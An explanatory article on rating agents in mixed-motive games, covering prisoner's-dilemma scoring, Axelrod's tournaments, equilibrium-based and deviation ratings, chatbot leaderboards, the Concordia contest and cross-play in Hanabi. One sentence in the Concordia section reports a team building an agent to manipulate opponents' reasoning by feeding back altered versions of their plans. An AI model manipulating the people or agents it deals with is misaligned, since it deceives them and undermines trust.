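A stable profile isn't necessarily a good one, either. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual betrayal has a NashConv of 0. Mutual silence has a NashConv of 2, because each prisoner could avoid a year in prison by betraying the other. But both prisoners serve two years less under mutual silence than under mutual betrayal. Ranking the two outcomes by NashConv would therefore put the worse one first, so studies of cooperation, such as those using the board game variant Welfare Diplomacy, also measure how well the whole group does.

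## Why winning matches and earning payoff come apart

Win rates and Elo ratings both need a rule for deciding who won, and in the prisoner's dilemma the obvious rule gives the win to whoever scored more. That rule replaces the game's payoffs with 1 for the player who scored more, 0 for the player who scored less, and 1/2 each for a tie. These payoffs always add to 1, so two players who could have gained together in the original game now have opposed interests.

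### A ten-round match

Two players play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they choose at the same time whether to cooperate (stay silent, in the original story) or defect (betray the other player). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 9. The table gives the row player's points.

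| | Against tit for tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 10 |

Always-defect beats tit for tat every time, and two players of the same kind tie, so win rates and Elo ratings both rank always-defect first. A player scores less than its opponent only in a round where it cooperates and the opponent defects, so a player that never cooperates can't finish behind. When only the higher score counts, always-defect has an exploitability of 0, the lowest possible, while tit for tat has the maximum of 0.5. A 30–30 match and a 10–10 match both count as ties.

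Some recent tests of language models score the prisoner's dilemma this way, with a win for the higher total. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of the same model play each other in different languages, to find out whether a model plays better in some languages than in others. One of its six games was the ten-round prisoner's dilemma above. Strength in a language was wins minus losses, as a share of games. For the model Ministral, the strongest and weakest of eight languages differed by 0.74 on this scale, and for Qwen by only 0.03. But unless a player forfeits by making an invalid move, the winner of a match is the copy that more often defected while the other cooperated. Ministral may just be more willing to defect in some languages, which would not make it more skilled in them.

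*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest with 944 language-model agents that included a three-player game. Players could talk before each round, and each chose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. The player with the highest total at the end got +1 and the others got −1, and the organisers turned these results into TrueSkill ratings. Players who tied for the highest total all got +1, so three agents who always defected got the same result as three who always cooperated.

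Adding a third player does give cooperation some value. With the payoffs above, two players who cooperate with each other and defect against the third each earn 4 points a round, while the third earns 2. Still, one team's trained agents ended up always defecting. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to a narrow range of training opponents, but the scoring rule probably also contributed, since a group that moved from defection to cooperation would have gained nothing under it.

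### Counting points instead of wins

Adding up each player's points preserves the difference between a draw at 30 points each and a draw at 10. Suppose two tit-for-tat players and two defectors each play the other three once. A tit-for-tat player earns 30 + 9 + 9 = 48 points and a defector earns 14 + 14 + 10 = 38, so the defectors tie for last place even though they never lose a match.

Now replace one of the tit-for-tat players with a third defector. The remaining tit-for-tat player earns 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, and each defector earns 14 + 10 + 10 = 34. Tit for tat has fallen behind because it lost its only cooperative partner. With *n* tit-for-tat players and *m* defectors, the totals are

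tit for tat: 30(*n* − 1) + 9*m*

always-defect: 14*n* + 10(*m* − 1),

so tit for tat leads when *m* is less than 16*n* − 20. One tit-for-tat player alone can never lead. Two lead against as many as eleven defectors, and three against as many as 27.

A single exploitable player can also reverse the order. If a player who always cooperates joins the original group of four, each tit-for-tat player earns another 30 points and each defector another 50, so the defectors lead 88 to 78.

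Total payoff measures what the game rewards, but it depends on the opponents a strategy faces. An evaluator can hold those opponents constant by testing against a fixed background population, but someone still has to choose that population.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, made this way of scoring famous through two computer tournaments. He reported the first in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and the second in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), and described both in his book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

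Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists wrote the fourteen programs that entered the first tournament. Each program played 200-round games with the payoffs above against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Axelrod ran the round robin five times and ranked the programs by their average points per game. Two players who always cooperate earn 600 points each in such a game, and two who always defect earn 200 each. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and came first with an average of 504.

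Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points when they played each other, and there were enough of them to raise one another's averages substantially.

Entrants to the second tournament received a detailed analysis of the first. It drew 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists, and Axelrod hid the length of each game so that nobody could plan a defection for the final round. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again. Nobody else submitted it, although the rules allowed them to. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

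Tit for tat won both tournaments without outscoring its partner in a single game. It can't, because it never defects first or more often than its partner. When only the partner defects, tit for tat falls 5 points behind, and it makes up those points as soon as the partner cooperates again. It therefore finishes level, or 5 points behind if the partner defects in the last round. It lost one game 236 to 241 to JOSS, a program that usually played tit for tat but also defected after about a tenth of its partner's cooperative moves. These defections set off a chain of retaliation that left both programs far below 600.

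Axelrod found that people have trouble ignoring their partner's score. He told his students to play as if each point were worth a dollar and not to care whether they finished ahead. But sooner or later one of them would defect to get ahead, the other would retaliate, and both would end up with less. He recommended that players ask instead whether someone else in their position could have earned more from the same partner, which amounts to comparing their play with a best response.

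### How much depended on the entrants

Axelrod did not regard a single tournament as definitive. He found three programs that would have beaten tit for tat in the first tournament had anyone entered them. One was the sample program he had sent to prospective entrants, tit for two tats, which defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, and it came 24th. It did badly against newcomers such as TESTER, which defected in the first round and, if its partner didn't retaliate, later defected in alternate rounds. TESTER never defected twice in a row, so tit for two tats never punished it. TESTER finished only 46th, because many other programs did retaliate.

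To see how far the second result depended on the field, Axelrod constructed six variants of the tournament with very different mixes of programs. Tit for tat won five and came second in the other. He also simulated a series of future tournaments in which each program became more or less common according to its score. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, had done well by exploiting weak programs. As these disappeared, it lost its source of points and eventually died out too.

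Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that Axelrod and many later writers drew overly general conclusions. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit for tat.) They ranked the programs in the first tournament by how many opponents each had outscored. Tit for tat came last, with none. JOSS outscored at least ten opponents, though it finished twelfth on points. The rank correlation between points and wins was −0.10, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional random errors, the correlation was −0.45.

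They also recalculated the first tournament as a two-stage event, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time. The program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, which came second in the original tournament, won 30% of the time.

A prisoner's dilemma tournament scored by wins would favour always-defect, even though most sports do count wins, as Rapoport and colleagues point out. The change of format is a fairer challenge, because the programs were still playing for points. But the finalists were mostly nice programs that earned nearly 600 points from each other, so a single unanswered defection, worth 5 points, could decide the final. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the eight nice programs against each other, tit for tat finished near the bottom, but fewer than ten points in over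 4,000 separated first from last.

The reprinted table of scores contains stronger evidence that the result depended on which programs entered. One low-ranked program, DOWNING, defected in the first two rounds and then tried to work out whether its partner was responding to its choices. Tit for tat and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program each earned about 600 from it, while the other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309. Axelrod called DOWNING a "kingmaker" for this reason. Without it, the same scores would have put the third-placed program first, with an average of 509, and tit for tat second, with 498.

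*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the tournament using the entrants' surviving code. Axelrod had played each pairing only five times, so luck could have affected the result. Tit for tat won about 63% of the 25,000 repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won about 31%. It resembled tit for tat but could break out of cycles of retaliation, and it stopped cooperating with partners that seemed random or mostly hostile.

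Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a modern collection of 209. Tit for tat won about 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 61% of those with three and 75% of those with four. It is hard to beat while Axelrod's entrants make up most of the field. But when all 209 newcomers joined, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, finished only 16th. Automated training had produced eleven of the fifteen programs above it. Tit for tat is also sensitive to mistakes. In the original field, a 1% chance of a move coming out wrong dropped it below tenth place.

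Knight and colleagues conclude that the 1980 field was especially favourable to tit for tat. Many entrants had read about its first victory and designed programs to cooperate with it, and on average the players cooperated 75% of the time. The winners in the larger field seem to have gained partly by exploiting weaker strategies. Their play fits a list of principles from earlier research, and the first of these, "Be a little envious", contradicts Axelrod's first piece of advice, "Don't be envious".

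The same caution applies to newer entrants. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, language models matched and sometimes exceeded the best of them. This is good evidence about how the models play against those opponents, but the re-runs show how much a different set of opponents can change the rankings.

### Prizes for rank reward spite

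Ranking entrants by total points gives them no reason to care about winning a particular match, but an entrant can move up only if another moves down. Entrants who care about their place can therefore gain by hurting a rival. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this argument in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

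He imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which players occasionally get a chance to remove 100 points from their partner's score, without losing any points themselves and without the partner finding out. A player who only wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank should always do it, and should even give up a few points for the chance. If Alice would otherwise lose to Bob by 480 to 500, she can give up one point to remove 100 of his and win by 479 to 400.

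Oesterheld guesses that spite has mattered little in the simple tournaments held so far because players couldn't hurt each other without losing much themselves. He expects complex games to offer more opportunities for spite. The incentive for spite also depends on the number of entrants. With two entrants, the contest is completely zero-sum, while in a large field a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place, and their programs can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum however many others take part.

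Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the problem in principle, but it would also pay people just for entering, and an entry fee to prevent this might bring the tournament under gambling law. Organisers also cannot control prestige, which is often the main reward and tends to go to whoever comes first.

### Two groups that play each other

Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants at random into two groups. Each entrant plays everyone in the other group and nobody in their own. The organisers then rank each group separately by the points its members earned. Alice never plays anyone she is ranked against, so hurting an opponent can't improve her place.

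Splitting the field into two groups gives less information about each entrant. In a field of 40, each program meets the 20 in the other group instead of all 39 others. (Oesterheld gives 19 instead of 20.) If the opponents are a random sample of possible strategies, this raises the standard error of a program's average score by about 40%.

In a very small field, the split can also separate the strategies that an evaluator wants to compare. With the same two tit-for-tat players and two defectors, tit for tat wins both groups by 39 points to 24 if each group gets one of each. But a random split has a one in three chance of putting both tit-for-tat players in one group and both defectors in the other. The tit-for-tat players then tie on 18 points and the defectors tie on 28, so neither group's ranking compares the two strategies.

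Outsiders may merge the groups' rankings anyway. In this example, the merged ranking would put always-defect first by 28 to 18, although tit for tat wins the full round robin by 48 to 38. The comparison is invalid because the groups faced different opponents. In a large field, random assignment makes the groups similar, so a merged ranking becomes a reasonable comparison, and a high place in it may bring prestige. Entrants who care about that ranking then again have a reason to hurt their opponents. If the organisers publish the programs, outsiders can also run a full round robin.

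Organisers can make merging harder by publishing less. They could report only how far each program finished behind the best in its group. But if both groups contain nearly identical programs, such as always-defect, a careful outsider may still be able to work out the original scores. Publishing only the rankings would presumably prevent that, but readers would not learn whether second place was close to first.

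When only the top places earn a reward, a program with a 10% chance of coming first and a 90% chance of coming last may be a better entry than one that reliably finishes between tenth and twentieth, even if the reliable program earns far more points on average. Splitting the field doesn't solve this problem. Hiding the scores could worsen it by making the gamble more attractive, because a close second place then earns less credit.

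## Ratings designed for general-sum games

Splitting a field in two removes the reward for hurting a rival, but an entrant's score is still an average over the opponents it met. Several newer methods keep the full payoff table and change how much each opponent counts. The evaluator treats each agent as an action in a meta-game, looks for a stable pattern of play in that game, and rates each agent by its payoff or frequency under that pattern. Agents that no sensible player would choose then have little influence on the ratings.

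Nash averaging rates strategies by how well they do against an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff. In the stag hunt, which is not zero-sum, the ratings would depend on whether the evaluator picked the equilibrium where both hunt stag or the one where both hunt hare. A rating method for general-sum games therefore needs a rule for choosing among equilibria, or a different definition of stability.

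### Evolution and voting

α-Rank, a method introduced by Omidshafiei, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaces equilibrium with a model of evolution. It takes in each player's payoff for every strategy profile and gives each profile a score. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, set out the steps. Imagine that a population of *m* identical agents stands behind each player. Now and then, one member of a population tries a different strategy. If the change raises its payoff by *Δ* while the other populations stay as they are, the new strategy takes over the population with probability

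(1 − e^(−*αΔ*)) / (1 − e^(−*αmΔ*)),

where *α* controls how strongly payoffs matter. (If *Δ* is zero, the probability is 1/*m*.) Each takeover moves the game to a new profile, and a profile's score is the share of time the process spends there in the long run. According to *OpenSpiel*, these scores are practical to compute in general games, unlike rankings that rely on Nash equilibria.

α-Rank measures how well a profile resists change, so it can give a higher rank to a profile in which both players earn less. In the stag hunt, a hunter who switches from stag to hare while the partner keeps hunting stag loses 1 point, and one who switches from hare to stag while the partner keeps hunting hare loses 3. The process therefore leaves "both hunt hare" much more rarely than "both hunt stag". With *m* = 10 and *α* = 1, it spends about 66 million times as long at "both hunt hare", although both hunters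 earn less there.

Voting methods use each task's ranking of the agents instead of payoffs. Besides maximal lotteries, Lanctot and colleagues consider several rules for combining these rankings into one. Copeland's method gives an agent a point for every rival it beats on a majority of tasks. Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. The evaluator chooses a rule by its properties, such as whether two sets of tasks that each give the same result must also give it when combined.

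If the two possible partners in the stag hunt act as voters, the stag hunter votes for stag (4 points against 3) and the hare hunter votes for hare (3 against 0), so the vote is tied. With a second hare hunter, hare wins by two votes to one. Some voting rules protect against copies of candidates, but Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that ignoring copies of voters would go against the spirit of voting.

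Elo still performs well when the aim is only to rank agents over many tasks. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared how quickly different methods approach the correct ranking as results come in. Elo was consistently reliable despite its theoretical flaws. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a voting-based method, did about as well on artificial data and clearly better on results from Atari games.

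### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, players choose independently, but they can often do better by following a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Suppose an adviser draws a strategy profile at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player which action to take. Before the draw, any player may opt out and commit to one fixed action. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains on average by opting out. It is called "coarse" because players decide before they hear the advice. In a correlated equilibrium, they must also be willing to follow the advice after hearing it.

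Let *σ*(*a*) be the probability of profile *a*, and let *u*(*a*) be Alice's payoff from it. Her deviation gain for an action *b* is

*δ*(*b*) = Σ *σ*(*a*) × [*u*(*b*, others' actions in *a*) − *u*(*a*)],

summed over all profiles. This is what she would gain on average by always playing *b* while the others followed the adviser. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player has a positive deviation gain for any action.

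Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, so every finite game has at least one coarse correlated equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria are also much easier to find than Nash equilibria. Their conditions are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find one, whereas a Nash equilibrium also requires the players to choose independently, which makes the problem nonlinear.

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* uses these equilibria to define payoff ratings. An agent's payoff rating is its average payoff when the adviser recommends it. For the couple choosing between opera and football, the adviser can toss a coin and send both to the same place. The wife's ratings are then 3 for opera and 2 for football. If they randomised independently at their mixed equilibrium, each choice would average only 1.2 for her.

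An agent that the adviser never recommends has no payoff rating, because there is nothing to average. The paper's solution is to relax the equilibrium conditions very slightly and spread the probabilities as evenly as the relaxed conditions allow, so that every agent receives some weight. However, adding a copy of an agent can change how the weight is spread, and so change the ratings.

### Deviation ratings

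*Deviation Ratings*, by Luke Marris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, solves the problem of copies by using the deviation gains as the ratings. No rating can be above zero. A rating of −2 means that a player who committed to that agent instead of following the adviser would lose 2 points on average.

A game may have many coarse correlated equilibria with different gains, so the method selects the strictest, where opting out costs the most:

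1. A linear program chooses the probabilities that make the largest deviation gain, across all players and actions, as small as possible.
2. The actions that prevent this number from going any lower receive it as their rating, which is then fixed.
3. The program runs again for the remaining actions, with the fixed ratings held in place, until every action has a rating.

Each round fixes at least one rating, so the number of rounds never exceeds the total number of actions. The prisoner's dilemma takes two rounds. Betrayal is the best response to whatever the other prisoner does, so its deviation gain can't be negative. The first round makes this gain zero by having both prisoners always betray, and fixes betrayal's rating at 0. A prisoner who stayed silent would then serve five years instead of three, so the second round fixes silence's rating at −2.

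The paper proves that the ratings always exist, because coarse correlated equilibria always exist. The ratings are also unique, because they come from the optimal values of linear programs, and each program has only one optimal value even if several sets of probabilities achieve it.

Deviation ratings are provably clone-invariant, meaning that copying an action doesn't change the ratings. The copy adds an opt-out condition to the program, but this condition is identical to the original action's and so rules nothing out. The copy also adds profiles, but their effects on everyone's deviation gains repeat those of existing profiles. The adviser can divide an action's weight among its copies in any proportion, but this creates no new combination of gains. *Deviation Ratings* presents its method as the first clone-invariant rating for general-sum games with any number of players. In two-player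 zero-sum games, the method gives the same ratings as Nash averaging, apart from a constant.

### Rating the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3 and a lone stag hunt 0. Suppose the adviser recommends "both hunt stag" with probability *w* and "both hunt hare" with probability 1 − *w*. Recommending a mismatch would only make opting out more attractive. The deviation gains are

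stag: *w* × (4 − 4) + (1 − *w*) × (0 − 3) = −3(1 − *w*)

hare: *w* × (3 − 4) + (1 − *w*) × (3 − 3) = −*w*.

The larger of the two ratings is lowest when they are equal, at *w* = 3/4. Both actions are then rated −0.75 for both players, and the program finishes in one round. Following the adviser earns 3.75 on average, while committing to either animal earns 3.

The ratings still tie, now at −2.91, when the payoff for catching the stag rises from 4 to 100. The adviser then recommends the stag only 3% of the time. A hunter who abandons a stag hunt now loses so much that even this rare recommendation is enough to deter hunters from committing to hare, and the remaining weight goes towards deterring them from committing to stag. *Deviation Ratings* defends its selection rule partly on the grounds that strict equilibria tend to have higher payoffs. In this game, the rule selects an equilibrium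 with an average payoff of 5.91, although another equilibrium has a payoff of 100.

Deviation ratings can fail to reflect what an agent does for its partner because of another property proved in the paper, offset invariance. The ratings stay the same if a player's payoff changes by an amount that depends only on the other players' actions. Suppose each hunter receives 100 extra points whenever the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag now helps the partner much more, but both ratings are still −0.75 because neither hunter can gain or lose the bonus by changing their own action.

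The methods disagree even about the original game:

| Method | Stag | Hare | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over both partners | 2 | 3 | Hare |
| α-Rank | almost none of the time | almost all of the time | Hare |
| Payoff rating | 4 | 3 | Stag |
| Partners as voters | 1 vote | 1 vote | Tie |
| Deviation rating | −0.75 | −0.75 | Tie |

The payoff rating favours the stag because it assumes that the adviser has matched the hunters, whereas the plain average, which assumes that half of all partners hunt hare, favours the hare. Each result is correct under its own assumption about partners, so a unique rating may not identify which agent is the better partner for a particular person.

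*Deviation Ratings* also reports a simulation that started with eight random strategies for each player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter. Deviation ratings brought the surviving strategies closer to equilibrium in both a zero-sum game and a general-sum game, while plain averages did so only in the zero-sum game. But average payoffs changed about equally under both methods, so getting closer to equilibrium didn't make the players better off.

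### Chatbot leaderboards

The best-known public ranking of language models, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), relies on votes. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena computes its scores by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, though people often call them Elo ratings. Both Elo and Bradley-Terry treat each vote as the result of a two-player zero-sum game.

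Arena has added several corrections to this basic model. Voters tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so since May 2025 the default scores have adjusted for length, headers, lists and bold text, as *RSI Arena* (2026) explains. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the votes when the two answers have the same style. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections from May 2026, for votes cast in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for a bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage held by models from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers.

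According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes, and reweights the votes so that scores don't depend on how often it pairs particular models. Next to each rank, it shows the best and worst ranks that the models' confidence intervals allow. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard has ranked models working as agents partly by behaviour, such as how often users have to retry.

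One number per model still can't reproduce all the votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. Similar models give similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this improved the predictions but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters most to a company measuring how much a new version of its model improves on the old one.

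*Deviation Ratings* raises a different objection, that the scores depend on which prompts visitors happen to send. Arena's log gives this some support. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, it noted that these chats involve longer and harder prompts and more programming, and warned that scores might shift slightly. Reweighting corrects for how often two models are paired, but it doesn't determine how much each kind of prompt should count.

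The paper argues that the natural description is a three-player game in which two players each choose a model and the third chooses a prompt. The model players have opposed interests. The prompt player's payoff is the size of the difference in quality between the two answers, whichever is better, so the prompt player shares the interests of whichever model player is winning. This makes the game general-sum. Nash averaging over tasks has the drawback that its second player looks for the tasks on which models do worst. The three-player game avoids this because a prompt that every model fails gives the prompt player a payoff of zero.

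Arena usually has only one pair of answers to each prompt, but this game requires every model's result on every prompt, so the researchers used LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place on results from August 2024. Each had a particular strength. Claude's, for instance, was generating code, and Gemini's was summarising. The tie is reasonable if nobody has said which skills matter, but a user who only wants code has a reason to prefer Claude.

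### Can copied prompts change the winner?

Liu and colleagues simulated what happens when developers try to maximise a rating. Their simulated models had different levels of several skills, and the prompts tested those skills in different proportions. In each round, they added a new model designed to get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill the first prompts tested most, because improving that skill raised the average fastest. Adding new prompts chosen to separate the models made the specialisation worse. With ratings based on an equilibrium of the three-player game, the new models kept improving at a range of skills.

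They then compared 17 real language models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. In their game, two players called the king and the rebel each choose a model, and the rebel is penalised for choosing the same model as the king. They rated models by deviation gain at a single equilibrium, which they selected with a measure that counts near-identical actions as one. At first, the ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models one or two places higher or lower.

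Next, Liu and colleagues added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even after 500. Its first place is weak evidence of quality because Gemini was judging its own answers, and they warn against reading the results as an objective assessment. Its stable rank is better evidence that the equilibrium rankings are less sensitive to repeated prompts than Elo, because both methods used the same judgments.

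Ratings should clearly ignore copies of a prompt when someone floods a leaderboard with them, but the case is weaker when thousands of people independently ask for the same kind of help, because that repetition shows what users need. Liu and colleagues found that a small set of prompts, those that best separate the strongest models, heavily influenced the ratings. Equilibrium ratings measure which models stand out on such prompts, so a weighted average over typical requests would be a better guide to everyday usefulness.

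### How the Concordia contest combined its scores

Language models can also interact in situations where they are both partners and rivals, rather than competing for votes. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia Contest, which tested 25 teams' agents in five kinds of written simulation, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2, so the teams competed on the instructions and program code around it.

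The simulations had randomised settings, which made raw scores hard to compare, so the organisers converted the results into wins and losses between agents and calculated Elo ratings. In the first phase, the agents played alongside characters that the organisers had written. The top five and the organisers' baseline, the "rational agent", played with one another in a second phase. The organisers recalculated Elo for these six to decide the winner.

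| Agent | First-phase Elo (rank) | Elo among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 |
| rational_agent | 1477 (16th) | 1459 |
| megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 |

Megamind, which led the first phase, finished last, below the baseline. It had led the eventual winner, cgcal, by only 24 Elo points, which implies winning 53% of comparisons. Ranking the first-phase agents with a voting rule instead of Elo would not have predicted the reversal. Under Copeland's method, megamind beat all 25 other agents and cgcal came second. Another voting rule put cgcal fourth, and ranked pairs put it eighth. Among the finalists, Elo and all three voting rules agreed on the top three, and the voting rules put megamind fourth instead of last, so changing the partners affected its position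 far more than changing the formula did.

Elo ratings also don't measure how much the agents achieved. They would be the same if every agent had achieved twice as much, as long as the order of their results didn't change. Smith and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible in its scenario and 1 the highest. The average was only 0.426, and five agents did significantly better than the baseline. Some contestants said the Elo scores didn't always match their intuitive idea of cooperation. One team described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment" and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating altered versions of their stated plans.

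## Cross-play scores for cooperative agents

Changing partners reversed the ranking of the Concordia finalists, who were partly rivals. Partners matter just as much in common-payoff games, where the players have nothing to compete for. Researchers usually train agents for these games by self-play and report a self-play score, the payoff the agents earn with their training partners. This score is a fair measure of the team, but it doesn't reliably predict how its members would do with other partners, because they may have settled on an arbitrary convention, like the two drivers who chose the left.

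### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking to each other. If they choose the same lever, both receive its payoff; otherwise they get nothing. When all ten levers pay 1 and nothing distinguishes them, the strangers can only choose at random, which earns 1/10 on average.

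Now suppose one of the ten levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers who choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. But only one lever pays 0.9, so two players who reason alike can both pick it and earn 0.9, which is nine times what they would average by choosing at random if all ten levers paid 1.

Self-play doesn't find this solution. Each agent trains with the same partner throughout, so the pair settles on one of the levers that pay 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, such pairs earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Their self-play score is higher than the 0.9 earned by a pair that uses the 0.9 lever, but with partners from other runs of the same method, they should score only 0.11 on average, while agents that use the 0.9 lever should still score 0.9.

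### The pairing table

A cross-play score is the average payoff when agents from separate training runs are paired. To calculate it, an evaluator trains the same algorithm several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. Each run produces one agent for each seat. Let *J*(*i*, *j*) be the average payoff when the first-seat agent from run *i* plays with the second-seat agent from run *j*. With *S* runs, these averages fill a table with *S* rows and *S* columns. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the scores as

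self-play score = (1/*S*) × Σ *J*(*i*, *i*)

cross-play score = 1/(*S*(*S* − 1)) × Σ *J*(*i*, *j*), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

gap = self-play score − cross-play score.

The self-play score is the average of the table's diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of everything else. Here is the table for four runs of the driving game, two of which settled on each side:

| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) | Run 4 (right) |
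|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1. Four of the twelve other entries are 1, so the cross-play score is 0.33 and the gap is 0.67. If each run is equally likely to settle on either side, the expected cross-play score is 0.5, so four runs give only a rough estimate. All four runs settle on the same side one time in eight, and the cross-play score is then 1.

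### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Swapping two levers that each pay 1 is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because the payoffs change. Other-Play trains each agent with a partner that follows the team's strategy under a random relabelling *φ*. For a team strategy *π* with parts *π*₁ and *π*₂, it maximizes

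*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)), averaged over all symmetries *φ*.

Suppose both agents choose the 0.9 lever with probability *p* and otherwise choose the same favourite among the other nine. In self-play they earn 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)² on average, which is highest when *p* = 0. After a random relabelling, the partner's favourite is equally likely to be any of the nine levers, so the average becomes

0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9,

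which is highest when *p* = 1. Agents trained this way therefore choose the 0.9 lever.

The program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training game and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm. The designer has to know the game's symmetries in advance.

### Scores in Hanabi

Hanabi's cards come in five colours and five ranks. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and try to build a stack of each colour in rank order. Each card they place scores a point, for a maximum of 25, and three mistakes end the game. A player can use a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. Since hints are limited, teams do better by giving them extra meanings, which are often arbitrary. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them during training to discourage meanings that depend on a particular colour.

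Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version trained to predict whether each of the agent's own cards is safe to play or discard. For each method, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
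| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD, Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD, card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD, card prediction, Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one mismatch, a SAD agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card".

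Other-Play improved cross-play scores a great deal, but it can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule. Card prediction raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play did, although it doesn't use symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that card prediction encouraged agents to act on what they knew about their cards.

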